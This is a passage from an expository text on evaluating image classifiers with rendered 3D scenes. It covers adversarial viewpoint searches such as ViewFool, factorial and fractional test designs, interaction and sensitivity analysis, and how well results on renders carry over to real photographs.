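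The comparison between the other two methods is also unequal, because finite differences need more renders per step. The researchers represented each angle by its sine and cosine, which made nine parameters. With two renders per parameter, a step takes 18 renders, so 100 steps take 1,800. Random search tried one new pose per step, or 100 in total, and would probably have done better with 1,800. The researchers also made the task easier for random search by choosing labels it had already found often. Finite differences gave the better result per step, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would still do so with an equal number of renders.

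### ViewFool's distribution of harmful viewpoints

A search for one bad pose may find a viewpoint so specific that moving the camera by a degree corrects the answer. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, looked instead for a whole distribution of viewpoints that cause errors. They described each viewpoint v by three camera rotations and three shifts, limited to a range in which people should still recognise the object. ViewFool then looks for the distribution p that maximises

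(average loss over viewpoints drawn from p) + λ · H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the distribution, which increases as the viewpoints spread out. The number λ (lambda) sets how much this spread counts. When λ is zero, keeping more than the single worst viewpoint has no benefit in the search.

The pictures came from neural radiance fields (NeRFs), networks that learn an object's appearance from many photographs or renders and can show it from new viewpoints. A NeRF is differentiable, but computing the gradient for a 400-by-400-pixel picture would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. ViewFool therefore samples 50 viewpoints from its current distribution at each step, measures the classifier's loss on each one, and shifts the distribution towards those with the highest loss. It repeats this 100 times, which takes 5,000 renders per object.

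Dong and colleagues tested 100 3D models. These are the error rates of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16:

| Source of viewpoints | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, within the permitted range | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| ViewFool, λ = 0 | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| ViewFool, λ = 0.01 | 88.8% | 82.1% |

For ResNet-50, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increased the standard deviation of the horizontal angle from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees, while the error rate fell by only 3.2 points. The network therefore failed across fairly wide ranges of viewpoints, not just at isolated ones.

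The researchers also filmed eight real objects from viewpoints close to the worst ones they had found. ResNet-50 mislabelled 81% to 100% of the frames for seven of the objects, but none for the eighth, an orange.

### ImageNet-V

Dong and colleagues used the ViewFool distributions for ResNet-50 to create a test set, ImageNet-V. It has 10,000 pictures, 100 for each of the 100 objects, all on white backgrounds. They tested 40 classifiers from 2022 and earlier. Most scored between 70% and 80% on ordinary views of the same objects, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large vision transformer trained with a method called MAE.

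Because the viewpoints were chosen to fool ResNet-50, the test might favour networks that work differently, such as transformers. The researchers' transfer tests help to check this. Six other convolutional networks had error rates of 79% to 87% on viewpoints chosen to fool ResNet-50, and 74% to 83% on viewpoints chosen to fool ViT-B/16. Swin-B, a transformer, had an error rate of 59% to 60% on both sets. Targeting ResNet-50 instead of ViT-B/16 therefore raised the convolutional networks' error rates by a few percentage points, but it doesn't explain most of Swin-B's advantage.

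ViewFool describes the viewpoints that cause errors for each object with one cluster, but a mug, for example, might be hard to recognise both from directly above and from below. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to several clusters per object. Training classifiers on the viewpoints it found made them more robust to changes of view. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes a larger test set built with this method, ImageNet-V+, which contains 100,000 pictures of 1,000 synthetic objects.

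### What each search can show

A random sample estimates how often a classifier fails over the range and distribution the tester chose. In Dong and colleagues' test, this estimate was 54.0% for ResNet-50. ViewFool's 88.8% is the error rate on viewpoints selected because they cause errors, so it is a poor measure of how common such viewpoints are. Likewise, 45% accuracy on ImageNet-V doesn't mean that a classifier fails on 55% of viewpoints.

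Even the 54.0% applies only to that range. On the more ordinary views used to train the NeRFs, the same ResNet-50 was wrong only 19% of the time, although some of this difference may come from imperfect NeRF pictures. An average over a grid covers even less, because it includes only the chosen values.

Random search is poor at finding rare failures. If 1,000 random renders produce no errors, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A classifier that labels millions of pictures could make thousands of errors at that rate. A guided search is more likely to find such failures, but if it finds none, it may have got stuck, because a classifier's loss can have many separate peaks across the range of poses.

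A tester can measure the failure rate on a random sample of scenes, then start guided searches from the renders where the classifier was least confident. The accuracy estimate should exclude failures found by the guided searches. To find out how common one of these failures is, the tester can draw a new random sample from the scenes around it and measure how far the errors extend.

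## Separating the effect of each control

When a test varies several controls at once, any error could be due to one control or to a combination of them. The tester can separate these effects by comparing average accuracies, but only if they rendered the right combinations of control settings.

### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a tester renders a mug at two zoom factors in front of two backgrounds. The table uses invented accuracies:

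| | Field | Mountain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom 1 | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Zoom 2 | 94% | 40% | 67% |
| Average | 92% | 60% | 76% |

Write a_ij for the accuracy at zoom i and background j. Then

overall mean: μ = the average of all the a_ij

main effect of zoom i: α_i = (average of a_ij over the backgrounds) − μ

main effect of background j: β_j = (average of a_ij over the zooms) − μ

interaction: γ_ij = a_ij − μ − α_i − β_j

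Here μ is 76%, the main effect of zoom 2 is −9 points and the main effect of the mountain is −16 points. Adding these gives a predicted accuracy of 51% for zoom 2 on the mountain. The actual accuracy is 40%, so the interaction is −11 points.

When a control has only two values, testers often give its main effect as the change from one value to the other. This makes the main effect of zoom 67 − 85 = −18 points and that of the background −32. The interaction is then the difference between the two zoom effects:

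(40 − 80) − (94 − 90) = −44 points

This is four times the −11 above, so a tester needs to state which definition a figure uses.

Doubling the zoom raises accuracy by 4 points in the field and lowers it by 40 on the mountain, so the main effect of −18 is an average that describes neither background. In a one-factor-at-a-time test starting from zoom 1 in the field, the measured effects would be +4 for the zoom and −10 for the mountain. Adding these to the starting accuracy would wrongly predict 84% for both changes together.

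### Sampling error

With 100 independent renders for each combination, the formula √(p(1 − p)/N) gives standard errors of 3.0 points for the accuracy of 90%, 2.4 for 94%, 4.0 for 80% and 4.9 for 40%. The interaction adds and subtracts all four accuracies, so its standard error is

√(3.0² + 2.4² + 4.0² + 4.9²) ≈ 7.4 points

An interaction of −44 points is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. An interaction of 10 points would be much less certain. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about 870 renders per combination.

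Each main effect is half of a similar sum, so its standard error is only 3.7 points, half that of an interaction. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as many renders.

### Accuracy or log-odds

The odds of a right answer are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Whether two controls interact can depend on which scale the tester uses. Here is a second set of invented accuracies, with the odds in brackets:

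| | Field | Mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom 1 | 90% (9) | 50% (1) |
| Zoom 0.5 | 75% (3) | 25% (1/3) |

Zooming out lowers accuracy by 15 points on the field background and 25 on the mountain, an interaction of −10 points. But zooming out also divides the odds of a correct classification by three on both backgrounds, which lowers the log-odds by 1.10 each time, so there is no interaction on the log-odds scale.

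The effect of a control can be correctly described as a change in accuracy or in log-odds. Accuracy suits readers who want to know how many extra errors to expect. Log-odds are better for comparing effects at very different accuracies, because a classifier at 98% accuracy can gain at most 2 percentage points. Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100% accuracy, and a common fix is to add 0.5 to both the number of right answers and the number of wrong answers.

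The interaction in the first example doesn't depend on the scale in this way. Doubling the zoom raises the log-odds by 0.55 in the field and lowers them by 1.79 on the mountain. Because the two effects have opposite signs, any scale that ranks accuracies in the same order will show an interaction.

### The orange in the mountains

A zoom factor of 2 was generally safe, but ResNet-18 failed on an enlarged orange in one mountain environment. Leclerc and colleagues found this interaction between zoom and environment by averaging accuracy over random poses for each pairing of the two.

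An average over environments could easily hide this failure. If accuracy at a zoom of 2 were 95% in nineteen environments and 0% in a twentieth, the average would still be about 90%. Varying one control at a time would also miss it, unless the default scene had that zoom or that environment.

The lowest accuracy in a large table is likely to be partly due to chance. Testing 5 zooms in 20 environments gives 100 accuracies, and about five will differ from their true values by more than two standard errors. Chance probably can't explain a fall from high accuracy to failure, but a tester can easily check by rendering the suspect pairing again with new poses.

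### Reading the dashboard

3DB's dashboard has three modes for each parameter, which correspond to parts of this analysis:

| Mode | What the dashboard does | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map axis | plots accuracy for every pairing of two parameters | their interaction |
| Slider | keeps only renders with one exact value | the result at that value (conditioning) |
| Aggregate | keeps renders with all values | the result averaged over the parameter |

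In a heat map of zoom against background, any two rows differ by the same amount in every column if the two controls don't interact. If the pattern changes as the user moves a slider for a third parameter, all three interact.

Aggregating can mislead if some combinations have more renders than others. If 90 of the 100 renders at zoom 2 show the field and 90 of the 100 at zoom 1 show the mountain, the first set of invented accuracies gives averages of 88.6% for zoom 2 and 81% for zoom 1. Zooming in then appears to raise accuracy by 7.6 points, although it lowers accuracy by 18 points when the backgrounds are balanced. A full grid avoids this problem, and a large random search mostly avoids it.

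The slider is limited in a different way because it needs an exact match, and a random search almost never draws the same value of a continuous parameter twice. To condition on zoom, a user can limit the search to a short list of zoom values.

### Two designs in one family of datasets

The datasets in *PUG* include an example of each main design. PUG: Animals has a full factorial design, so its 215,040 images cover every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles.

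PUG: ImageNet changes one factor at a time. For each of 724 objects, it has this many images:

| Factor | Images per object |
|---|---|
| Background | 64 |
| Camera orientation | 18 |
| Object orientation | 18 |
| Texture | 9 |
| Light | 7 |
| Size | 6 |
| Total | 122 |

This makes 724 × 122 = 88,328 images. The paper's summary gives seven sizes, but its detailed list gives six, which fits this total. Rendering every combination of the factors would take about 5.7 billion images with six sizes, or 6.6 billion with seven. At the rendering speed of PUG: Animals, 64 graphics processors would take about three and a half years to produce 6.6 billion images.

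PUG: Animals lets a tester estimate any interaction among its five factors, such as whether a grass texture makes an animal harder to recognise on a grassy background. Each pairing of animal and background appears in 48 images, and each pairing of background and size appears in 1,120. But the dataset covers only animals, and only a few values of most factors.

The full crossing also lets researchers leave chosen combinations out of a classifier's training data. In *PUG*, a ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds scored 80% on the other 14, and accuracy fell considerably when training covered only 30. Surprisingly, including every background for some of the animals lowered accuracy on the missing combinations for the rest. Including every texture for some animals did raise that accuracy, once at least ten animals had every texture. Researchers couldn't run these comparisons on PUG: ImageNet,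 because none of its images has two changed factors.

PUG: ImageNet covers far more objects and values. It can show how each factor affects accuracy while the others stay at their defaults, but not whether that effect would be larger, smaller or reversed in a different setting. A classifier that recognises a tilted kettle on the salt flat, where most of the tests take place, may still fail on the same tilted kettle in a crowded bar.

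### Results by factor

These are some of the accuracies on PUG: ImageNet that *PUG* reported in 2023, in percent:

| Model | ImageNet | Object yaw | Object roll | Size | Texture | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 13.6 | 29.5 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.4 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 8.9 | 34.6 |
| Swin-B | 83.6 | 56.9 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 19.1 | 42.0 |
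| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 47.5 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 6.1 | 30.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 33.0 |

The effect of a factor is the difference between its accuracy in the table and the accuracy on the default scene, which the table doesn't include. Accuracy is lowest in the light tests, but that doesn't establish that light does the most harm, because those tests have their own default scene, an opera house. If ResNet-50 scored 45% on the default salt flat and 15% on the default opera house (both figures are invented), changing the size would lower accuracy by 9.3 points and changing the light by only 1.4.

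The missing figures are easy to calculate from the dataset. The background images include one of each object on the salt flat and one of each in the opera house, with everything else at its default.

Even with these figures, the changes would be more severe in some columns than in others. One of the six yaw values is 0 degrees, so a sixth of the yaw images show the default scene, while the smallest roll is 45 degrees. Part of the gap between yaw and roll therefore comes from the choice of angles.

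Comparisons down a column are safer, because every model classifies the same images. Swin-B has the highest accuracy for every factor in the table except texture. This could be because it handles changes well or because it recognises rendered objects better in general, and the default accuracy would help to tell which.

*PUG* also compared the models' accuracy on ImageNet with their accuracy for each factor. The correlations ranged from −0.10 for texture to 0.61 for camera roll, and none was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that ImageNet accuracy is unrelated to accuracy for each factor, because the published p-values imply a sample of nine models, in which a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant. Eight of the ten correlations were also positive.

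### Testing the same object before and after

A paired comparison tests each object twice, before and after one change, with everything else the same. Suppose a tester does this with 1,000 scenes and gets these invented counts:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 670 | 130 |
| Wrong before | 30 | 170 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. If b scenes go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the standard error of the change over n scenes is

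√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which is 1.2 points here. Two separate sets of 1,000 scenes would give a standard error of 1.9 points, and matching the paired test would take about 2.5 times as many renders. Pairing helps because an object that is hard to recognise is usually hard both times, so its difficulty cancels out.

Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, used pairs to compare two types of network that may not recognise rendered objects equally well. For each object and lighting, they chose an easy reference view and asked whether the network would still be right after a change. Their measure is

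conserved share = (scenes right both before and after) / (scenes right before)

In the invented example, it is 670/800, or 84%.

Their dataset has 272,000 images of 92 everyday objects in a kitchen, under 27 kinds of lighting. They compared five versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, with five versions of Swin, a transformer, matched for size and ImageNet accuracy. They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five, because the objects stood on a table and "dining table" is also an ImageNet class.

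ConvNeXt usually kept more of its correct answers than Swin when the object turned, the camera moved or the object shrank, but Swin did slightly better when another object blocked most of the view. The best network, a large ConvNeXt, kept about 73% of its correct answers when the camera moved from an elevation of 45 degrees to directly overhead.

Ruiz and colleagues also tried to separate pose from lighting. When the camera circled an object, it sometimes faced a bright window, so the light changed along with the view. In a second test, the camera stayed still and the object turned, and ConvNeXt's advantage was smaller. They suggest that ConvNeXt handles changes in light better. The background is another possible cause, since a circling camera also captures different parts of the kitchen.

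The conserved share can't measure improvements because it includes only scenes the classifier got right before the change. If a change makes 100 right answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same, but the conserved share falls below 100% and the change looks harmful. Ruiz and colleagues found that adding an object that partly blocked the view sometimes corrected ConvNeXt's answer. Reporting both b and c, the counts of changes in each direction, avoids the problem.

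The two networks also start from different sets of correct answers. If ConvNeXt recognises more objects in the reference view, its set probably includes harder ones, which puts it at a disadvantage. A stricter comparison would use only the scenes that both networks classify correctly in the reference view.

### Changing one factor, two factors or all of them

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, combined several designs in one dataset of about 7 million images. They took 2,700 objects from 54 classes and varied pose, position, size, lighting colour and background:

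| Design | Values | Images |
|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 101 per factor, or 25 backgrounds | 1.1 million |
| Every pair of factors | 11 per factor, or 10 backgrounds | 3.1 million |
| All factors together | 1,000 random combinations per object | 2.7 million |

A full grid would have 11⁴ × 10 = 146,410 combinations per object, or about 395 million images in total.

They adapted eleven pretrained models to the 54 classes, using images in which nearly everything was at its default value, and then tested them on new objects. They did this both by fine-tuning the whole model and by training only a simple classifier on its features. Unlike the PUG: ImageNet table, their results subtract the accuracy on the default scene. These are the averages, in percentage points:

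| | Fine-tuned | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on default scenes | 82.7% | 72.3% |
| Change of pose | −50.0 | −42.0 |
| Change of background | −22.1 | −26.2 |
| Change of size | −20.2 | −22.7 |
| Change of position | −6.4 | −5.8 |
| Change of lighting colour | −3.2 | −2.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that changes in position and colour did little harm because ordinary training already includes shifted and recoloured pictures. No simple edit to a photograph can imitate a new pose.

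The results on joint changes concern training, so they don't show how much accuracy falls when two factors change together at test time. Varying one factor in training often made the models more robust to others as well. But when only 5% of the training objects varied, the drop in accuracy from a change of position or lighting colour rose to almost 40 points, apparently because the models overfitted to those few objects.

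Varying all five factors in training helped most with pose, although varying any single factor other than pose had helped least with pose. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that pose needs variation in several factors at once. A simpler explanation is that pose was one of the five factors and had the most room to improve. Comparing five-factor training with training that varies only pose, using the same number of images, would test their conclusion.

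### Rendering part of the grid

A fractional factorial design renders a planned part of the full grid. Suppose a tester adds a third control, light, to the first example. Crossing all three would take eight combinations, but the tester renders these four:

| Zoom | Background | Light | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Field | Bright | 90% |
| 2 | Field | Dim | 94% |
| 1 | Mountain | Dim | 80% |
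| 2 | Mountain | Bright | 40% |

Each value of each control appears twice, so the plan looks balanced. Now suppose that light has no effect at all, which is why the accuracies match the earlier ones. The tester would still calculate

(90 + 40)/2 − (94 + 80)/2 = −22 points

for bright light. This is half the interaction of −44 between zoom and background. In this plan, light is bright exactly when zoom and background are both at their first value or both at their second, so its effect and their interaction are impossible to tell apart. Statisticians call this aliasing.

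Larger plans can avoid the most troublesome aliases. Five controls with two values each have 32 combinations. A well-chosen half of them is enough to estimate the mean, all five main effects and all ten interactions between pairs, as long as no three controls interact.

Another option is to spread random scenes over the whole space and fit an equation to the results. *MAPS* (2026) does this with nine scene parameters and 5,000 scenes per object, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. For each scene it records the classifier's margin, which is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. A linear equation estimates the separate effects of the parameters, and a second equation adds squares and products:

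margin ≈ c₀ + Σ c_i x_i + Σ c_ii x_i² + Σ c_ij x_i x_j

The products of parameters capture interactions between them. With nine parameters, the equation has 55 coefficients, so there are about 90 scenes per coefficient. A grid with five values per parameter would need almost two million scenes.

In the linear fits, camera parameters had the strongest influence on all the models tested. Camera roll, camera elevation and background saturation mattered considerably, while the power and direction of the light mattered less. AlexNet and VGG-16, two old convolutional networks, were generally less accurate than transformers as the scenes varied.

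The ranking depends on the ranges, because a parameter that varies over a wider range can change the margin more. A straight-line fit can also miss an effect completely. If a lamp causes errors when it is behind the object but not when it is in front, the errors rise and then fall as the lamp moves from the front around the object and back, and the best straight line may be flat. The low rank of light direction is therefore less certain than the high rank of the camera.

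### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based sensitivity indices, also called Sobol indices, express each control's importance as a share of the total variation in accuracy. For a control x, the main index S and the total index T are

S = Var(average accuracy at each value of x) / Var(accuracy)

T = S + the shares of all interactions that involve x

In the first example, the four accuracies have a variance of 458 around their mean of 76. Squaring the effects divides this into three parts:

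| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 9² = 81 | 18% |
| Background | 16² = 256 | 56% |
| Interaction | 11² = 121 | 26% |

Zoom has a main index of 18% and a total index of 44%. A large difference between the two indicates that the control's effect depends on other settings. A total index near zero means the tester can hold the control constant without losing much.

A standard way to estimate both indices for d controls takes N(d + 2) renders, where N is the size of the random sample. With nine controls and a sample of 10,000, that is 110,000 renders, or about 18 minutes at the 100 images per second that Leclerc and colleagues achieved. The calculation assumes that the controls vary independently. The indices have no sign, so the tester has to look at the accuracies to see which values cause errors.

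### Interactions in recent studies

Li's background test estimates an interaction unusually cleanly, although it uses pasted photographs rather than renders. Its plain grey background serves as a default, which the PUG: ImageNet table lacks. No other background clearly raised accuracy by more than a point over the grey one.

On new photographs, accuracy was 6.6 points lower with the hardest pairing of objects and backgrounds than with random pairings. Every pairing uses each kind of object and each kind of background once, so the main effects always add up to the same total. The difference must therefore come from interactions between objects and backgrounds.

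Interactions can also begin in the image itself, before any classifier is involved. *Beyond Additive Composition* (2026) combined darkness and snow in 200 photographs. It raised the strength of one from 0.3 to 0.5 while holding the other at levels from 0 to 0.8, and measured the average change in the pixels. This change depended on the strength of the other effect. White snow, for example, stands out more against a dark scene. If a classifier shows an interaction between snow and darkness, this pixel comparison helps to show how much of it was already in the image.

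### When accuracy is already near zero

A classifier that gets almost nothing right can't get much worse, and this floor effect can make a control look harmless. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained only a simple classifier on the features of a model called MAE, it lost the least accuracy of any model, 7.2 points on average. But it was right on only 21.1% of default scenes. Changing the pose reduced that to 7.3%, a loss of about two thirds of its correct answers, compared with 58% for the average model. After fine-tuning, MAE scored 73.3% on default scenes and had the largest average loss, 30.5 points.

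The same problem affects parts of PUG: ImageNet. Of its 151 classes, 15 had an average accuracy below 5% with a ResNet-101, and submarines, shirts and loupes (small magnifying glasses) scored zero. A tester can learn almost nothing from these objects about which factor matters, but including them lowers the accuracy in every column. Testers can leave out objects that a classifier fails to recognise in the default scene, as long as they report how many they left out.

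Floor effects are a bigger problem when measuring interactions, because the first change may leave no accuracy for the second to remove. *It's Not Just More Demos* (D'urso, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that control robot arms from camera images. One program stacked cubes in 90% of normal scenes, but in 0% of scenes with distracting objects and 3% of scenes with several changes at once. Because distracting objects alone reduced its success rate to 0%, adding a second change couldn't have lowered it further, so the results can't show whether the changes reinforce each other.

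A second program, which passed a cube from one arm to another, did better with several changes (39%) than with changes to the look of the table and background alone (9%). This doesn't mean that the changes cancelled out, because, as D'urso and colleagues point out, they didn't match the severity of different kinds of change. They treated the combinations as separate stress tests. To measure an interaction, the tester has to use the same values alone and together, and choose values mild enough that performance can still drop further.

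### Parameters that change together

No analysis can separate the effects of two properties that always change together. An environment map changes both the background and the lighting, so adding more renders with ordinary maps can't show which one caused an error. Different camera settings can also produce equally bright pictures, which makes it hard to assign an effect to any one setting.

Links between controls are easy to overlook in photographs. Yuan and colleagues consider why automatic exposure did so badly on the printed pictures in ImageNet-ES Diverse. If a print fills only a small part of the frame and is surrounded by a white page, the camera may set its exposure for the page and leave the print too dark. The size of the print, the camera's metering and the lighting would then all affect the same score. They conclude that separating these causes would require either the original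 uncropped photographs or new experiments that vary each cause independently.

Testers sometimes link parameters on purpose to reduce the number of renders. The dataset in *Seeing Is Not Addressing* (2026) crosses 10 patterns, 12 colours, 8 shapes and 12 contexts, with two renders of each combination, giving 23,040 images. Each context changes the pose, viewpoint, lighting and background together. This is sensible for studying pattern, colour and shape, because every combination of them appears in every context. But if accuracy drops in one context, the tester has to render new scenes that change pose, viewpoint, lighting and background separately to find the cause.

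## Whether the results hold for real photographs

A rendered test is useful only if a classifier that fails on a render also tends to fail on a photograph of the same scene. Any difference in its behaviour between the two is called the reality gap. The 3DB team measured this gap most directly, by rebuilding 80 rendered scenes in a real room. ResNet-18 was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both in about 85% of cases. Other researchers' tests using only photographs show that real scenes also cause measurement problems.

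### Where renders and photographs differ

Some of the gap comes from geometry. A 3D scanner can round off sharp edges or miss thin parts, and a scene with one object in front of a background is simpler than most real rooms. Leclerc and colleagues list the need for high-quality 3D models and the simplicity of their scenes as limitations of 3DB.

Surface materials are harder to copy than shapes. Photogrammetry, which builds a 3D model from photographs, tends to store reflections as part of the object's colour. When the tester turns a scanned hammer, the highlight stored on its head turns with it, whereas the highlight on a real hammer depends on where the lamp and the camera are. Leclerc and colleagues adjusted the reflectance and roughness of their scanned objects by hand to reduce this problem.

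An environment map also simplifies the lighting, because it treats every lamp as infinitely far away. If a real mug moves from 1 metre to half a metre from a small lamp, it receives four times as much of the lamp's light. A mug rendered with the map stays equally bright when it moves.

Renders and photographs have different kinds of noise. A ray-tracing renderer estimates each pixel from a limited number of light paths, which leaves grain, and halving the grain takes four times as many paths. The sample files that Leclerc and colleagues published use only 16 samples per pixel, followed by a denoiser, which can smooth away fine texture along with the grain. A phone's photograph has sensor noise, sharpening and compression instead. A render may differ from a photograph in ways that affect a network even when people mistake it for a photograph, which was the standard Alcorn and colleagues set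 for their renders.

How much these differences matter depends on the network. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) compared two networks that detect cones in real and simulated pictures of a lab. The network trained on simulated pictures behaved very differently on real ones, but the network trained on real pictures behaved similarly on both. This is encouraging for tests of ImageNet classifiers, which are also trained on photographs, although a cone is a much simpler object than a power drill.

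### When the gap cancels out

A tester who wants to know the effect of a control doesn't need the same accuracy on renders and photographs. Write A_R and A_P for the accuracy on renders and on photographs, with 0 for the default scene and 1 for the changed one. Then

effect in photographs − effect in renders = (A_P1 − A_R1) − (A_P0 − A_R0)

The right-hand side is the gap after the change minus the gap before it. Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 50% on renders and from 80% to 60% on photographs. The gap is 10 points both times, so the renders give the correct effect of −20 points.

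Renders mislead when the controlled change also alters how much they differ from real photographs. For example, as the scanned hammer turns, the highlight fixed in its surface texture may be in a plausible place from one side and an impossible one from another. Part of the apparent effect of rotation would then come from the scan. A matte object would be safer for this test.

### Accuracy before any control

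Leclerc and colleagues rendered each of their objects in an easy pose on a plain white background and compared ResNet-18's accuracy with its accuracy on ImageNet's photographs of the same class. Their results, sorted here by the difference, vary widely:

| Object | Renders | ImageNet photographs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84% | −66.5 |
| Pitcher | 7.9% | 52% | −44.1 |
| Teapot | 47.8% | 80% | −32.2 |
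| Mug | 13.4% | 42% | −28.6 |
| Shoe | 59.2% | 82% | −22.8 |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54% | +11.6 |
| Golf ball | 95.0% | 82% | +13.0 |
| Banana | 96.8% | 82% | +14.8 |
| Sandal | 88.0% | 66% | +22.0 |
| Drill | 63.3% | 40% | +23.3 |
| Lemon | 100.0% | 76% | +24.0 |
| Orange | 98.5% | 72% | +26.5 |
| Tennis ball | 100.0% | 68% | +32.0 |
| Baseball | 100.0% | 66% | +34.0 |
| Power drill | 87.5% | 40% | +47.5 |
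| Spatula | 76.1% | 18% | +58.1 |

The averages are fairly close, at 69.8% for the renders and 62.8% for the photographs. But the typical difference for a single object is 31 points, and the correlation between the two columns is only 0.17. A tester therefore can't use ResNet-18's good results on photographs of bowls to predict how it will do on this rendered bowl with much more accuracy than without them.

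The lower accuracy on some renders may also have causes other than poor rendering. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, usually of different objects in ordinary surroundings, while each render shows one particular object on white. The choice of object can make a large difference. ResNet-18 scored 24 points higher on one drill than on the other, although both belong to the same ImageNet class. Four of the five objects with lower accuracy on renders are containers for food or drink, so the absence of their usual contents or a table setting may also have reduced accuracy. The photograph figures are uncertain too, with a standard error of about 7 points for the mug.

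This table helps testers avoid blaming a control for errors that occur anyway. Suppose a tester puts the mug and the tennis ball in front of a new background and gets accuracies of 12% and 60% (both invented). The tennis ball has lost 40 points from its score on white and the mug only 1.4, even though the mug's accuracy is lower. The mug's small loss may be a floor effect, since its score on white was already low.

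### Rebuilding renders in a real room

To compare renders with photographs of the same objects, Leclerc and colleagues modelled a studio room in 3D. They reproduced its shape and materials from reference pictures and its lighting with a high-resolution environment map. Some of the objects came from YCB, a collection of everyday items with published 3D models, and the researchers bought and scanned others. The comparison used eight objects, including the mug.

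They first ran ResNet-18 on renders of each object in realistic positions and orientations in the virtual room. For each object, they then chose five renders that the network had labelled correctly and five it had mislabelled, for a total of 80 scenes.

To recreate a scene, the researchers first put the real object roughly in place. A phone app then laid a translucent copy of the render, or just its edges, over the live camera view. The researchers adjusted the object until it lined up with the overlay, then photographed it with a handheld iPhone 12 Pro. They ran the same network on the photograph and recorded whether it classified the object correctly.

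The network was right on both images or wrong on both in about 85% of the scenes (roughly 68 of the 80). Two wrong answers counted as agreement even if the labels differed, so the experiment doesn't show that the network made the same mistake on both images.

### Reading the 85% figure

The network classified half of the 80 selected renders correctly, so if its results on renders and photographs were unrelated, they would agree 50% of the time, however accurate it was on photographs. If it classified every photograph correctly, for example, the results would match for the 40 correct renders and differ for the 40 wrong ones. With 50% agreement expected by chance, the observed 85% corresponds to an error consistency (κ) of 0.7. The standard error of the agreement is about 4 percentage points if the scenes are independent, and probably more because they involve only eight objects.

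Leclerc and colleagues also define two predictive values, which separate the correct renders from the wrong ones:

positive predictive value = share of correct renders whose photographs were also classified correctly

negative predictive value = share of wrong renders whose photographs were also classified wrongly

Overall agreement is the average of these two values because there were 40 renders of each kind. If one value were 100%, the other would be 70%, which is the lowest either can be. The negative value matters most to someone looking for failures, and even at 70%, most of the failures found in simulation would also occur in the real room.

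Renders can miss most real failures even when both predictive values are high. Suppose both values are 85% and a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 renders. It would fail on 15% of the photographs matching those 900, which is 135 failures, and on 85% of the photographs matching the other 100, which is 85 more. The renders would have predicted only those 85 of the 220 failures, or 39%. The classifier's error rate would be 22% on photographs, compared with 10% in simulation. Balanced samples can't reveal this problem because half of their renders are failures by design.

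Some of the disagreement may come from the photography. A handheld camera never matches the rendered view exactly, and a small change of pose can flip a label when the network has little confidence in it. To measure this, two people could independently photograph their own recreation of each render. If the network were right on both photographs or wrong on both in only 90% of pairs, misalignment could account for most of the 15% disagreement, rather than the renderer.

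Renders matched photographs better for objects with simple, non-metallic surfaces, such as the bowl, mug and sandal, than for the hammer and drill. The problem with scanned reflections could explain this, but each object had only ten scenes, so one or two photographs can change its score by 10 or 20 points. Leclerc and colleagues say that confirming the explanation would take a larger study. The bowl and mug scored badly on plain renders, but those renders predicted the results on photographs fairly well, so the low baseline scores may have more to do with these particular objects than with unrealistic rendering.

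The experiment also tested a favourable case, because few rendered scenes copy a real room this carefully. The 85% may not hold for objects placed in downloaded environment maps. The experiment compared single scenes, so it didn't measure whether turning a mug has the same average effect in photographs as in renders. Photographing each object before and after one controlled change would test that directly.

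Ordinary photographs provide some supporting evidence. In the heat map of the rendered mug, ResNet-18 appeared to do worse when the side opposite the handle or the inside of the mug was visible. Leclerc and colleagues inspected ImageNet's validation photographs and found that the network also performed poorly on mugs whose handles were hidden and on mugs seen from higher angles. These photographs weren't matched to the renders, but they show that the pattern isn't limited to one 3D model.

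### Random viewpoints in real homes

A tester can also control real scenes by telling people how to arrange them. For the test-only dataset *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected photographs of household objects in real homes, with the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint chosen at random. Online photographs are hard to interpret because such factors are linked. Mugs, for example, mostly appear upright on tables. Random assignment breaks these links, so a classifier can't rely on the table to recognise a mug.

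*ObjectNet* reports a drop of 40 to 45% in classifiers' performance on these photographs compared with other benchmarks. The drop shows how badly the networks of the time coped with unfamiliar conditions, but not how much rotation, background and viewpoint each contributed. All three changed together, and the photographs also show different objects in different homes from those in ImageNet. To separate the effects, a researcher would have to compare ObjectNet's photographs with one another, using the settings assigned to each.

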